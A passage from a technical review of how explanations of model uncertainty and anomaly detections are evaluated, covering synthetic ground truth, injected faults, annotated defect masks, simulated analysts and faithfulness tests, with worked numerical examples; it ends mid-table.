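Counterfactuals need a different kind of ground truth, one that shows whether the proposed change really removes uncertainty. A change can make a model certain without making the input any clearer. Antorán and colleagues show a digit that looks covered in random specks, yet the model is more certain about it than about the clean original.

CLUE tries to avoid such results by searching only among realistic inputs. Its generative model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses inputs into short codes and then decodes them. CLUE starts from the code for the uncertain input and adjusts it for at most 35 steps. It measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the features, which favours changing only a few of them.

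To find out whether the changes address the real source of uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate it:

1. They trained a generative model on a real dataset, including both the inputs and the outcomes. From then on, they treated this model as the true process behind the data.
2. They used it to generate artificial data. On these they trained the model under test, a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many plausible versions of itself. They also trained the separate generative models that some explanation methods need.
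3. They generated more artificial inputs, selected those about which the network was uncertain, and produced a counterfactual for each.
4. They asked the true process how uncertain the outcome was for the original input and for the counterfactual. The difference is the amount of uncertainty that the explanation removed.

Suppose the true process gives an input a 50% chance of each of two outcomes, which is 1 bit of entropy. If the counterfactual has chances of 90% and 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits, so the explanation removed 0.53 bits. If the counterfactual lowered only the network's estimate of uncertainty, the true chances would still be 50% each and the explanation would score zero.

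Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with local sensitivity and with U-FIDO, an existing method for explaining predictions that they adapted to uncertainty. U-FIDO selects some features and replaces them with their expected values under a generative model, given the remaining features. All three methods have a setting that balances small changes to the input against large reductions in uncertainty. For each method, they tried many values of this setting and kept the one with the best combined score, where 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible. One version of the score penalises distance from the original input, and the other penalises counterfactuals that are less plausible than the original under the true process.

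| Dataset and type of uncertainty | Sensitivity (distance) | CLUE (distance) | U-FIDO (distance) | Sensitivity (plausibility) | CLUE (plausibility) | U-FIDO (plausibility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0 |
| LSAT, aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.672 | 0.070 | 0 |
| COMPAS, epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| COMPAS, aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.122 | 0.044 | 0.303 |
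| Wine, epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.691 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Wine, aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Credit, epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.623 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Credit, aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.454 | 0.009 | 0.628 |
| MNIST, epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.682 | 0.273 | 0.450 |
| MNIST, aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.146 | 0.516 |

On distance, CLUE and U-FIDO each win four of the ten comparisons, local sensitivity wins one, and all three methods tie on the remaining one. On plausibility, CLUE wins six and U-FIDO three, with one tie. Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE performs best on plausibility in eight of the ten, but their figures show at most seven, even if the tie counts as a win.

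The tie on COMPAS was also at a poor score, as none of the methods did better than an explanation that left the input unchanged. Such an explanation would get the best possible mark for distance and the worst for uncertainty removed, giving a combined score of 0.707. Local sensitivity did little better than an unchanged input in most of the other comparisons.

CLUE's advantage is clearest on the MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, but U-FIDO wins every comparison on LSAT, which has only four features. The researchers suggest that CLUE works better on complex data because it searches among short codes instead of changing features directly.

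The plausibility scores may also favour CLUE because the "true process" is itself a type of variational autoencoder, and CLUE returns only inputs that such a network has produced. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO also uses a generative model, so both methods should benefit equally, and that the amount of uncertainty removed depends only on how the process relates outcomes to inputs, which the explanation methods' generative models have no access to. This is a good defence of the distance scores but is less convincing for plausibility, because U-FIDO keeps some original features and replaces others, while CLUE's counterfactual comes entirely from the decoder. CLUE's largest gain over U-FIDO is in plausibility, the score that depends most on the generator, as one would expect if the test favoured CLUE.

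### Why epistemic uncertainty needed an indirect score

The generator gives the true probability of every outcome, which determines the aleatoric uncertainty, but the epistemic uncertainty depends on the network. Antorán and colleagues therefore measured how far the network's prediction error fell between the original input and the counterfactual. They calculated the error by comparing the network's prediction with the most likely outcome under the generator. The reasoning is that a network tends to make larger errors where its epistemic uncertainty is high, so a counterfactual that leads back to inputs like the training data should reduce the error, while one that only raises the network's confidence should not.

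The error can also fall when no ignorance has been removed. Suppose the true chances of two outcomes are 55% and 45%, and the network predicts exactly that. It has nothing left to learn about this input, but its error against the likelier outcome is −log 0.55, or 0.60 nats. If the counterfactual has true chances of 95% and 5%, and the network also predicts these exactly, the error is only 0.05 nats. The measure credits the explanation with removing 0.55 nats of "epistemic" uncertainty, although all the uncertainty was aleatoric. Conversely, removing ignorance can leave the error unchanged if the network's versions disagree but their average is already right. The epistemic scores in the table are therefore weaker evidence than the aleatoric ones.

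### From artificial to real data

Success on a simple data generator shows that a method can separate the causes of noise from the causes of the prediction when there are few features and the noise follows a simple rule. Failure is a reason to doubt the method on harder problems. But success may not carry over to real data, where features are often correlated in complicated ways and the variable that would have explained the noise may be missing.

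Li, Qiu and Shi, in *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that common estimates of aleatoric uncertainty use only the model's outputs, and so mix real noise with errors from a model that does not suit the data. This can happen with s, the variance output of Iversen and colleagues. If the noise has a variance of 4 but the prediction is consistently off by 3, the training formula is minimised when s = 4 + 3² = 13. An explanation of s may then highlight the feature whose effect on the mean the model got wrong, even though that feature has nothing to do with the noise. An experimenter can keep this error small by choosing a generator that the model fits well, but cannot do the same with real data.

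Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two categories are too coarse to cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss. They distinguish a model's uncertainties from the processes that generate its training and test data. A data generator provides ground truth about the process, which is not necessarily the right ground truth for a particular model's uncertainty.

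Koenen and colleagues also applied their method to real data, where the true causes of uncertainty are unknown. In a model of daily bike rentals, whether it was a workday strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the uncertainty of the whole day's forecast. Morning temperature and humidity showed the opposite pattern. This is plausible, but there are no known causes to check it against. On electricity data, the researchers estimated the entropy of forecasts from Chronos, a large pretrained forecasting model, in two ways and got substantially different results. They could not tell which was closer to the truth.

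Antorán and colleagues' generators are a compromise because they learn the relationships between features from real data. Such generators tend to smooth over the unusual details that often make a model uncertain. The researchers gave theirs more capacity to reproduce these details and added a second autoencoder to prevent the poor-quality samples that the extra capacity can produce. They also repeated the comparison on the original real datasets.

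Antorán and colleagues had no true process to compare against for these datasets, so they measured how much of the network's own uncertainty each counterfactual removed and how far the counterfactual was from the nearest training example. For each input, they divided the uncertainty removed by the distance, then averaged the ratios. CLUE had the best average ratio on four of the five datasets, and U-FIDO had the best on Wine. They conclude that the agreement with their synthetic results suggests the synthetic test is unbiased.

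The agreement is weaker than this count implies. Averaging ratios gives heavy weight to inputs with very small distances. On Credit, local sensitivity removed more uncertainty on average than CLUE (0.224 against 0.147) and stayed closer to the training data (0.770 against 1.025), yet CLUE had the better average ratio. Dividing the average reduction by the average distance would make local sensitivity best on Credit and U-FIDO best on COMPAS, leaving CLUE best on three of the five datasets. The real-data test also relies on the network's own uncertainty, so it is less able to detect a counterfactual that fools the network.

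On MNIST, the synthetic and real-data results do match. CLUE did best in all four synthetic comparisons, and on the real images it removed the most uncertainty and stayed closest to the training data. On LSAT, U-FIDO did best in all four synthetic comparisons, but CLUE did slightly better on both measures with the real data.

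## The case for known causes of anomalies

Explanations of anomalies look easier to test than explanations of uncertainty. An experimenter who corrupts a temperature reading knows what is wrong with the record. Many natural defects are also visible, unlike a model's epistemic uncertainty. An annotator can see a scratch in a photograph of a metal part and draw around it.

Some researchers inject faults and check whether an explanation identifies the right features. Others compare the explanation with a region or time interval that an annotator marked. Siddiqui and colleagues instead simulated an analyst with a trained classifier, which receives the features in the order given by the explanation until it detects the anomaly.

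### Injected faults

Feng (2023), in *PARs*, explains anomalies with rules that normal records follow. In an example from a water tank, the valve is open whenever the level is above 10 and the pump is on, so a valve that is closed under those conditions is the suspected fault. To compare these rules with other methods, Feng needed tables of real data with the abnormal features marked. Feng knew of no public ones, so created them:

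1. Feng took datasets from ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection benchmarks, and trained two detectors on 80% of each. Feng kept the 17 datasets on which both detectors had an F1 score of at least 0.5 on the remaining data. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies found), and its maximum is 1.
2. In normal records from the test data, Feng changed one to three randomly chosen features and recorded these as the true abnormal features.
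3. Feng ran the detectors on the changed records and kept only those that they flagged.
4. Each explanation method then listed the features it suspected, starting with the strongest suspect.

The score is the hit rate, the share of the true features that appear among the first suspects on the list. The hit rate at 100% uses as many suspects as there are true features, and the hit rate at 150% uses 1.5 times as many. Suppose the true features are 2 and 6, and the list of suspects is 2, 3, 6, 1, 5, 4. The first two suspects include only feature 2, so the hit rate at 100% is 0.5. The first three include both true features, so the hit rate at 150% is 1.0.

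| Method | Hit rate at 100% | Hit rate at 150% | Average rank at 100% | Average rank at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARs | 0.66 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| ATON | 0.62 | 0.71 | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| SHAP | 0.59 | 0.68 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| COIN | 0.54 | 0.65 | 3.53 | 3.18 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.48 | 4.47 | 4.35 |

PARs did best at 100%, but allowing one more suspected cause changed the order. At 150%, ATON had the highest average hit rate, while SHAP had the best average rank across datasets.

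The averages also combine tests of very different difficulty. If records with one, two and three changed features were equally common, random guessing would give a hit rate at 100% of 67% on the skin dataset, which has only three features, and about 6% on satellite, which has 36.

The methods in the table explain two different things. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's responses near the input, explain why the detector raised an alarm. Feng points out that PARs, COIN and ATON explain why the record is abnormal, whatever the detector responded to. If a detector flags a record mainly because of a feature that Feng did not change, SHAP is penalized for describing the detector correctly, as is the answer "temperature" in the three-sensor example.

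Scoring only flagged records makes this less likely, because the detector reacted to the record. But the detector may have already flagged the record before the change, or come close to flagging it. The selection also removes faults too subtle for these detectors to catch, so the hit rates don't cover them.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

An injected fault is a good test only if it resembles real faults. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, shows how much the type of fault matters. Diop generated artificial data with 50, 100 or 200 strongly correlated features and altered three or six of them to create anomalies. For some anomalies, Diop shifted each chosen feature separately. For others, Diop moved the chosen features together in a direction in which they normally vary very little, so each value stayed close to normal and only the combination was unusual.

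Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.95. If both read one standard deviation above average, their squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of abnormality that allows for correlation, is about 1. If one reads one standard deviation above average and the other reads one below, the squared distance is 40, although neither reading is unusual on its own.

Diop measured how often an explanation ranked a feature that caused the anomaly above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The comparison included ECOD, which examines each feature separately, and two versions of Diop's own detector, WAND. WAND examines the data from many directions and bases its explanation on those in which a record stands out.

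| Method | Separate shifts | Broken correlations |
|---|---|---|
| WAND, gradient version | 0.993 | 0.680 |
| WAND, direction version | 0.977 | 0.660 |
| ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 |
| SHAP | 0.887 | 0.632 |
| LIME | 0.585 | 0.504 |

A benchmark with only separate shifts would have made the problem look nearly solved. A score of 0.68 is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking, though Diop writes that WAND handles both types of anomaly. ECOD did even worse than its explanation score suggests, because it hardly detected the broken correlations. Its detection score was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.91 for WAND. Feng's hit rates do not separate these two types of fault, so they cannot show whether a method has the same weakness.

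Diop also applied a proxy measure to 33 real datasets, where ECOD's explanations did worse than LIME's. Diop concludes that real anomalies are rarely confined to individual features. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because both the data and the measure changed, and because ECOD explained its own scores while LIME explained WAND's.

### When the planted answer is not the only one

Correlated features can also make the cause of an anomaly ambiguous. Suppose both sensors in the earlier example read +1, and an experimenter changes the second reading to −1 and records the second sensor as the cause. Changing the first reading to −1 would make the pair normal again just as well as restoring the second. The two readings don't show which sensor the experimenter changed, so a method that names the first sensor loses points for an answer that fits the data equally well.

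The length of an explanation can also affect its score. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2021) used artificial data with 867 records, ten of them anomalies. Some of the anomalies stood out in a particular pair of features and the others in a particular trio, so the correct explanation of the whole group consisted of those five features. The researchers added between 15 and 95 features of random noise after running the detectors, so the noise could not have affected the decisions that the methods had to explain.

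They compared their own system, PROTEUS, with versions that used SHAP or CA-Lasso, an older method for explaining outliers. These versions always returned ten features, of which at most half could be correct, so their precision could not exceed 50%. PROTEUS could return fewer, and its precision never dropped below 50%. Recall is the fairer comparison, since PROTEUS could not return more than ten features either. PROTEUS found nearly all the true features however much noise there was, while SHAP and CA-Lasso were particularly sensitive to noise.

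Some benchmarks use real outliers but rely on detectors to decide which features explain them. *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) describes nine such datasets created by Xu and colleagues. They reduced each dataset to ten principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original features. Three detectors then scored each outlier on every possible subset of the components, and each detector's highest-scoring subset was treated as a correct explanation. Each outlier therefore has three reference explanations, one from each detector. A method that matches one of them has reproduced a detector's result but has not necessarily found the cause of the anomaly.

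### Defects that annotators outline

Images allow researchers to use real defects without guessing which features are responsible. MVTec AD, a widely used benchmark for industrial inspection, covers ten types of object and five types of texture. According to *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026), it contains 4,096 normal images and 1,258 anomalous ones, with 73 types of defect such as scratches and dents. Annotators masked the defective pixels in each anomalous image. Many detectors produce an anomaly map, which scores every pixel and so serves as an explanation of where the problem is.

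The simplest way to compare a map with a mask is a pointing score, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the defect. Overlap scores use the whole mask. The tester marks every pixel that scores above a chosen threshold. Intersection over union (IoU) then divides the number of pixels in both the marked area and the mask by the number in at least one of them. Pixel F1 combines precision and recall, calculated over individual pixels.

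Suppose an image has a million pixels, and a scratch covers 1,000 of them. The same anomaly map can score very differently at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Scratch pixels marked | Other pixels marked | IoU | Pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 9,990 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 800 | 400 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random normal one. For this map it is at least 0.99, because even the low threshold marks only 1% of the normal pixels. But those pixels cover ten times the area of the scratch. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images*, a 2022 survey, says that AUROC was the dominant measure in the field, although it does not accurately reflect localisation when only a tiny proportion of the pixels are anomalous.

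The choice of score can decide which method appears better. In a comparison in *SwinAD* (2026), the rival detector Dinomaly had higher pixel AUROC but lower F1 and lower average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when defects are small. The paper attributes this to blurrier boundaries and more false positives in Dinomaly's maps.

Larger defects also count for more in IoU. Suppose an image contains a dent of 9,900 pixels and a scratch of 100. A method that outlines the dent perfectly but misses the scratch has an IoU of 0.99, while one that outlines only the scratch has an IoU of 0.01. Both would get full marks for pointing. *BMAD* (2023), a benchmark for medical images, warns that AUROC has a similar weakness, since a method can misplace a small tumour with little effect on its score.

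Per-region overlap gives every defect equal weight. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) defines it as

PRO = (1/K) Σ |P ∩ Cₖ| / |Cₖ|,

where P is the set of marked pixels, K is the number of defective regions, and Cₖ is the k-th region. In the example, finding only the dent and finding only the scratch both score 0.5. But marking the entire image would score 1, so researchers plot the overlap against the share of normal pixels marked by mistake and calculate the area under the curve up to a limit.

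Evaluators also choose that limit, and *EfficientAD* (2023) reports results for both 30% and 5%. In the image with the 1,000-pixel scratch, a 30% limit includes results with up to about 300,000 wrongly marked pixels. The paper on MVTec 3D-AD strongly discourages high limits for this reason.

The choice of threshold can also make results look too good. Some papers report the best F1 that any threshold would achieve, but finding it requires the masks, which a factory would not have. *AUPIMO* (2024) points out that this score involves a choice of threshold, and recommends using only normal images to set the conditions of the test. *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition on the newer MVTec AD 2 dataset, adjusted its threshold to maximise F1 on the public test images. The benchmark limits the effect of such tuning by keeping the masks for two further test sets secret. Entrants receive the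 images, but only the official server can calculate the scores (*SuperADD*, 2026).

Users may not need exact outlines. *Teacher Encoder-Student Decoder Denoising Guided Segmentation Network for Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that industrial and medical users often care more about finding each defect, even partially, than about classifying every pixel, and proposes a score that counts defects rather than pixels. This seems right for an inspector who only has to know where to look, but a surgeon who needs to know the extent of a tumour would want a score that measures overlap.

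### Missing objects and incomplete labels

All these scores assume that the annotators marked every anomaly. If an explanation highlights a real speck of dust that the annotator ignored, the test counts it as an error. Labels for whole records can also be incomplete. *AIDA* (2022) describes a record labelled normal that lies close to a labelled outlier, and all the detectors in its comparison flagged both. The paper concludes that detectors can score badly because the labels cover only outliers of a particular kind.

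For some anomalies, it is not clear what to mark. MVTec LOCO, a set of 3,644 images, includes "logical" anomalies, in which every part looks normal but the arrangement is wrong. According to *UniSLAD* (2026), these include missing objects, and the dataset still gives each anomaly a mask. Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025), in *SALAD*, faced this problem when they created artificial anomalies to train a detector. An extra screw in a bag of screws has no single correct location, so they marked all the screws. With a mask like this, an explanation that highlighted one surplus screw out of three identical ones would cover only a third of the marked area, although removing that screw would correct the anomaly.

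Li, Yu and colleagues tested a coarser explanation in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026). Their detector combines several scores, some intended for logical anomalies and others for structural ones, such as scratches. The explanation gives the anomaly type whose scores contributed more, and can include a count such as "label: 0 vs. 2", which testers would have to check as a written claim. The type matched the dataset's label for 73.8% of anomalies on average, but for only 52.9% of those in images of pushpins, little better than choosing at random.

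This agreement is evidence that the explanations identify the known type of anomaly. It is weaker evidence that they are largely faithful to the detector, which is how Li and colleagues interpret it. The explanations come directly from the scores that the detector uses, so a mismatch with the label could mean that the detector found a logical anomaly through unusual texture, in which case the explanation would still be faithful.

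### Faults that unfold over time

In sound recordings and other time series, the annotation is usually a time interval. In *Exathlon*, Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) combined injected faults with annotated intervals. They ran ten data-processing applications on a cluster of four computers over two and a half months, recording 2,283 measurements every second. They disturbed some runs, for example by stopping the incoming data or using up the processors' capacity, and produced 97 anomalies of six types.

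Each anomaly has two intervals. The root cause interval usually covers the period of the disturbance, and the effect interval lasts until important measurements return to normal or the application crashes. Jacob and colleagues set the end of the effect interval by hand, using their knowledge of the system. When they shut down a worker process, the system restarted it after ten seconds, but the two intervals together lasted 23 minutes on average. An explanation that highlighted only those ten seconds would identify the cause but cover less than 1% of the anomaly.

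The benchmark makes this choice explicit by measuring recall at three increasingly strict levels. At the first level, a detector gets full credit for an anomaly if it raises an alarm at any point during the anomaly. At the second, credit depends on how much of the anomaly's interval the detector covers. At the third, early coverage counts for more.

| Detector | Any alarm | Share covered | Early coverage |
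|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which forecasts the next values | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the data | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The LSTM produces short spikes, which are enough to alert an operator but give little indication of how long the problem lasted. A fourth level also penalises repeated alarms for the same anomaly.

These scores measure whether a method finds the right time, but an operator also needs to know which of the 2,283 measurements to look at. Exathlon doesn't specify the correct measurements for each fault, even though Jacob and colleagues caused every fault themselves. Stopping the incoming data, for example, affects the number of records received, the number processed and the processor time. For one such fault, the methods EXstream and MacroBase returned one feature and eight features, respectively. Jacob and colleagues think both answers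 might be correct, because the features are correlated.

They therefore tested whether an explanation based on part of an anomaly could be used to detect the rest of it. MacroBase's explanations had an average precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.75, compared with 0.68 and 0.53 for EXstream. When they applied the explanations to other anomalies of the same type, recall fell to 0.59 for MacroBase and 0.32 for EXstream. They could not test LIME this way because it returns only weights, which cannot classify new data.

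The researchers also used the known fault types to check whether anomalies of the same type received explanations with similar features. On their scale, 1 means the same features every time. EXstream scored 1.42 across different samples of one anomaly but 3.72 across anomalies of the same type. Some of the variation between anomalies may be legitimate, since the same disturbance can affect two applications differently.

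Jacob and colleagues, like Feng, kept only faults that were visible in the data, and removed some runs by hand because the injection had failed to produce a clear effect. This makes the labels more reliable, but also makes the benchmark easier than monitoring a real system, where some faults barely show.

### The simulated analyst

Siddiqui and colleagues scored their ordered lists of features without labeling the cause of any anomaly. Their simulated analyst is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on the true labels of normal and anomalous records. After receiving each new feature, it estimates the probability that the record is normal. The score is the number of features required for this probability to fall to a set threshold, so lower is better.

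Suppose the estimated probabilities after one, two and three features are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08. The analyst needs two features at a threshold of 0.3 and three at a threshold of 0.2 or 0.1. Siddiqui and colleagues had no basis for preferring one of these thresholds, so they averaged over all three, which gives a score of 2.67 in this example.

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every feature, and the researchers found the usual workarounds unreliable. They therefore trained a separate forest for every possible set of features. A dataset with 11 features has 2,047 such sets, so they limited the main experiment to datasets with three to 11 features.

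They started with seven public datasets, treated some of the classes or values in each as anomalies, and drew samples with different proportions of anomalies. This produced more than 10,000 benchmarks. They trained a detector on each one and explained the true anomalies among the 10% of records that it rated most abnormal.

The experiment compared two ways of choosing features. The marginal method picked the features that looked most abnormal on their own, while the dropout method picked those whose removal made the record look most normal. Each had a simple version that rated features separately and a sequential version that accounted for earlier choices.

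All four methods did better than random lists. Marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout methods and were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. On shuttle, one of those four, the marginal methods came close to the best possible score, while the dropout methods were closer to random.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that dropout gives a weaker signal for the first few choices. Suppose a record has three independent features, two of them four standard deviations from average and one exactly average. On its own, an abnormal feature has a probability density of about 0.0001, clearly different from the average feature's 0.4. But if one abnormal feature is removed, the other still makes the record very unlikely, and the density rises by only about 0.00005. Small errors in the detector's estimates could easily hide that change.

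The sequential versions did hardly any better than the simple ones, except for a small advantage on one dataset. They helped more with a perfect detector. One reason may be that the anomalies were easy to recognise. A method that could consult the analyst and choose the best features needed close to one feature on average for most of the datasets. The benchmarks therefore mainly test whether a method can find one revealing feature, and are less informative about anomalies that depend on a combination of features, such as Diop's broken correlations.

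The same applies to KDDCup, a larger dataset of network traffic. The researchers used about 620,000 records, about 4,000 of them intrusions, with 41 features each. They could not train a forest for every set of features, so they trained about 7,500 as the test required them. With marginal explanations, the analyst needed slightly more than one feature on average, which is almost the best possible result, while dropout methods did much worse.

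A low score shows that the first features are enough to recognise the anomaly, not that they caused it. If two features carry the same information, the analyst can recognise the anomaly from either one. Because the analyst has learned from labelled anomalies, it may also recognise an intrusion from a number that would mean nothing to a person. In the three-sensor example, an analyst trained on records of healthy and faulty machines would probably not recognise a fault from a high temperature, which also occurs on hot days. The answer "vibration" would score better, even though it describes the detector less accurately.

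Siddiqui and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the choice of analyst, because different classifiers have different biases. They did not repeat the experiments with another type of classifier. Their score also measures only how quickly the analyst recognises true anomalies, although a good explanation would help an analyst dismiss false alarms quickly too.

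## The case for testing explanations against the model's own behaviour

A simulated analyst has to learn from labelled records, and a planted-fault test needs a fault that the experimenter introduced. When a detector in a working factory raises an alarm, nobody has labelled the data yet, but the engineers can run the detector again on a changed input. If an explanation attributes the alarm to the temperature, they can reset that reading to normal and see whether the anomaly score falls.

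Researchers who favour this approach treat an explanation as a claim about the model, so they judge whether it is true by how the model behaves. They don't need human participants or a known cause for the uncertainty or anomaly, and they can test explanations on the deployed system with its real inputs.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a legal reason for caring about faithfulness. American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the main reasons, which have to describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The rule is partly meant to discourage discrimination, which a lender could hide by giving a harmless reason when the model had relied on the applicant's race. In the three-sensor example, the answer "vibration" would similarly hide the detector's oversensitivity to hot weather.

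An explanation often leaves its exact claim unstated. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight tests of faithfulness, all of which compare the model's output on the original input with its output on changed inputs. Some check whether the attributions predict the size of each change in output. Others alter the features the explanation names and look for a large change in output, or alter all the other features and look for a small one.

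These tests can disagree. Suppose a detector's score is the larger of two squared deviations, both equal to 16, and an explanation names only the first sensor. Resetting that sensor leaves the score at 16, which suggests that the explanation is wrong. Resetting the other sensor also leaves the score at 16, which suggests that it is right. The tests disagree because the first sensor is enough to cause the alarm but is not necessary for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

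### Feature flipping

In feature flipping, the tester replaces the highest-ranked features one by one and tracks how far the uncertainty falls. Suppose two explanations rank the same three features in different orders. The table gives the remaining uncertainty as a share of the original.

| Features replaced | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
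| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both rankings end at 0.2 because by then the tester has replaced the same three features. To summarise each curve, the tester averages each pair of neighbouring values and then averages the results, which gives the normalised area under the curve. Ranking A scores (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.43, and ranking B scores (0.95 + 0.7 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.67. Ranking A is better because it puts the feature with the largest effect first.

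Feature flipping uses only the order of the features, so an explanation that gives three features 90%, 8% and 2% of the responsibility gets the same score as one that gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test of the weights themselves. The test multiplies each feature's weight by the change in that feature, then adds the results to predict the change in the model's output. The explanation's infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions.

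In the three-sensor example, resetting the temperature from 4 to 0 lowers the score by 16. A weight of 4 predicts this exactly, while a weight of 2 predicts a fall of only 8, giving a squared error of 64. A weight of 8 is the slope of the squared deviation at 4, so it accurately predicts the effect of a tiny change in temperature, but for the full reset it predicts a fall of 32, twice the true figure.

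Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known explanation methods each minimise infidelity for a particular kind of change. Slopes are best for tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values are best when the tester removes groups of features with certain probabilities. The tester's choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best.

### Attributing an ensemble's disagreement

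Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, used feature flipping to test a new uncertainty attribution method. It explains ensemble variance and starts with an ordinary feature attribution for each model's prediction. Suppose the five models that priced the very large house attribute their predictions to its size and location as follows, in thousands of dollars:

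| Model | Size | Location | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| 2 | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| 3 | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| 4 | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| 5 | 800 | 150 | 950 |

The models disagree mainly about the effect of size. The variance of the predicted prices is 13,000, of which 12,240 is the variance of the size column and 40 is the variance of the location column. The remaining 720 is twice the covariance between the columns, which measures how far the two attributions rise and fall together. Bley and colleagues proved that these terms always add up to the variance of the predictions, provided each model's attributions add up to its prediction.

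The simplest version reports only the variances, 12,240 and 40. Another version adds half of the 720 to each, giving 12,600 and 400. The simple version can be misleading when disagreements cancel out. If one model attributes 500 to size and 300 to location, and another does the reverse, both predict 800 and the ensemble variance is zero, but the simple version still assigns 10,000 to each feature.

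Bley and colleagues nevertheless found that the simple version usually did better at feature flipping. They suggest this is because the interactions between features hold only near the original input, and each replacement moves further from it. They drew replacement values from a model of the training data, given the features that remained. The scores below are averages over seven datasets, using the 100 most uncertain test inputs from each. They ran the test both with ensembles of ten networks and with dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off neurons.

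| Explanation method | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Bley and colleagues, variances only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Bley and colleagues, covariances divided | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly to the uncertainty | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its neurons, working backwards layer by layer until it reaches the input features. Both versions of Bley and colleagues' method in the table use LRP to explain the individual predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

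The simple version's lead over direct LRP is fairly small, at about 7% for ensembles and 11% for dropout. With ensembles, Shapley value sampling beat the simple version on one of the seven datasets. The result for sensitivity analysis is clearer, since it did worst in both columns. This method uses the slope of the uncertainty at the input, much like the local sensitivity method that misled participants in CLUE's user study, so the proxy measure and the human study agree here.

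Bley and colleagues also tested their method on uncertainty with a known cause. They trained networks to classify faces as male or female without any pictures of people in eyeglasses, then trained a copy of the networks further on the missing pictures. They explained the uncertainty on the 100 test pictures with eyeglasses where it fell most after this extra training, since the missing pictures had probably caused it. The original networks' uncertainty was attributed mainly to the eyeglasses, and the extra training greatly reduced the eyeglasses' share of the attribution. A similar experiment with hats gave the same result.

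### Lowering an anomaly score

The same kind of test works for anomalies, with the anomaly score in place of the uncertainty. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this test as an explanation method. The researchers replace a sensor's recent readings with its median from the training data and recompute the anomaly score. If the score falls sharply, they treat the sensor as a suspected root cause. An explanation produced this way is bound to do well on a test that resets one sensor, because the method and the test are the same calculation. The researchers warn that these attributions describe the detector and do not guarantee a physical cause.

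In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested an explanation with a separate score. The anomaly score is the error in an autoencoder's reconstruction of a record. Their method finds the features with the largest errors, then uses SHAP to find which other features contributed to those errors. In their example, a 30-year-old with no illnesses is prescribed a large amount of painkillers. The autoencoder reconstructs a much smaller amount, partly because of the patient's age and health.

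To test the explanations, the researchers took 400 anomalies from each of two datasets and replaced the values of the features named in each explanation. They tried two replacements, the feature's average value and the autoencoder's reconstruction. They compared SHAP with LIME and with randomly chosen features.

| Features replaced | Credit card fraud, average values | Network attacks, average values | Network attacks, rebuilt values |
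|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
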